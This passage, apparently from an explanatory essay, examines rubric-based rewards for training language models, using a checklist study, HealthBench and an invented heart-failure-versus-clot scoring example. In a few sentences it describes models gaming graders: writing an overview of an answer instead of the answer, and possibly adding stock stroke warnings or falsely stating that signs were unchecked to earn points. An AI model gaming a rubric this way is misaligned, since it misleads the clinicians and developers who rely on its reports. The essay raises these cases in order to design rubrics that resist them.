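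The model in training then writes two answers to each instruction, and an AI judge scores both from 0 to 100 on every question. If a program can check the question exactly, such as whether the answer contains three commas, its result is averaged with the judge's score. The total is

*score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + …) / (w₁ + w₂ + …)*

where each *w* is a weight and each *s* is the score on that question. The researchers kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one question, and trained the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each.

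With the checklist method, a model with 7 billion parameters improved on all five benchmarks. On InFoBench, which measures how many of a user's requirements an answer meets, its score rose from 78.1% to 84.1%. Using the judge in almost the same way without a checklist lowered the score to 76.1%, so the checklist seems to have mattered. The advantage over reward models was less consistent than the paper's title suggests. The better of two public reward models reached 83.5% on InFoBench, and the other did much better than the checklist method on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness.

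OpenAI's HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark, uses rubrics to score answers in 5,000 conversations about health. For these rubrics, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria, each of which adds or subtracts points, and an AI model judges which ones an answer meets. OpenAI compared the model's judgments with physicians' own. This comparison is a good test of whether the model applies the criteria as doctors would, but it can't reveal a criterion that none of the doctors thought to write.

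Neither the checklist experiment nor HealthBench tested false claims that the rubric writers would themselves expect to be true. The checklist experiment mostly measured how well a model follows instructions, and HealthBench treats the physicians' criteria as the standard.

### When the authors share the prior

Suppose doctors who all expect heart failure write a rubric for summaries of breathless patients' cases. They compare two summaries of one case. The first attributes the breathlessness to heart failure and omits the patient's knee operation, while the second reports the operation and suggests a blood clot in the lung. The scores in this example are invented.

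| Criterion | Weight | Blames the heart | Suggests a clot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the most likely cause | 100 | 90 | 60 |
| Gives current medicines | 50 | 80 | 80 |
| Leaves out unnecessary detail | 50 | 90 | 70 |
| *Total with these three criteria* | | *87.5* | *67.5* |
| Reports recent surgery and any one-sided leg pain | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| *Total with all four* | | *58.3* | *78.3* |

On the first three criteria, the wrong summary scores 20 points higher than the better one. With scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and β = 5 in the theory's formula, training multiplies the odds of the wrong summary over the better one by about 2.7. The fourth criterion reverses both the ranking and the effect of training, but only if its weight is above 40. Doctors who consider clots unlikely might include the criterion and still give it too little weight.

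The third criterion shows how a rubric can penalise true information as well as fail to reward it. A judge who is sure the problem is in the heart may see an old knee operation as irrelevant. The checklist researchers added a similar requirement to every list because early versions of their model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The requirement prevents this cheating, but it also leaves the judge to decide what is off topic.

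The problem remains when a model writes the criteria. In the checklist experiment, the models that wrote the sample answers, the larger model that turned their failures into questions, and the judge all belonged to the Qwen2.5 family. If the whole family had learned the same false claim, the sample answers might all repeat it, and the larger model would probably not list it as a failure.

The researchers rated lists based on sample answers as more comprehensive than lists written from the instruction alone (82.0 against 74.0), but GPT-4o rated them as less comprehensive (64.8 against 69.2). Completeness ratings, whether from a person or a model, miss any gap that the rater can't think of.

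### Criteria from past misses

Developers can reduce this dependence on opinion by taking criteria from recorded mistakes. Ely and colleagues partly did this by using published data, along with their own experience, to choose which diagnoses to mark as commonly missed. Khan and colleagues suggest drawing on reports from doctors and patients, in addition to searching hospital data for such mistakes. Doctors in one hospital service reported more suspected errors when they had reminders, scheduled time for reflection and monthly progress reports.

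The research by Newman-Toker and colleagues, which linked missed strokes to harmless explanations for dizziness, especially in younger adults, could supply a criterion. A rubric for AI summaries could include this question:

*If the summary gives a harmless cause for dizziness, does it report how well the patient could walk and whether their eye movements were normal, or state that the record doesn't say?*

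Trouble walking and abnormal eye movements can both point to a stroke. The rubric question about these signs applies at any age, so a judge can't skip it because a 30-year-old seems unlikely to have a stroke. It rewards reporting facts about the signs rather than mentioning stroke, since a model could add the same stroke warning to every summary. The judge also needs to see the patient's record. Otherwise the model could earn the points by falsely stating that nobody had checked the patient's walking or eye movements.

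This approach depends on someone having found the earlier mistakes. It also relies on doctors' errors, which may differ from an AI system's. A summary tool might leave out operations that a doctor would always ask about, so developers would also need records of AI errors that reviewers approved.

Developers could test whether such criteria help by training two copies of a model. One copy would be trained on a rubric that experts wrote from their own judgment, and the other on a rubric drawn from misses recorded before a certain date. Developers would then give both copies cases that doctors missed after that date and compare how often each copy repeated the mistake.
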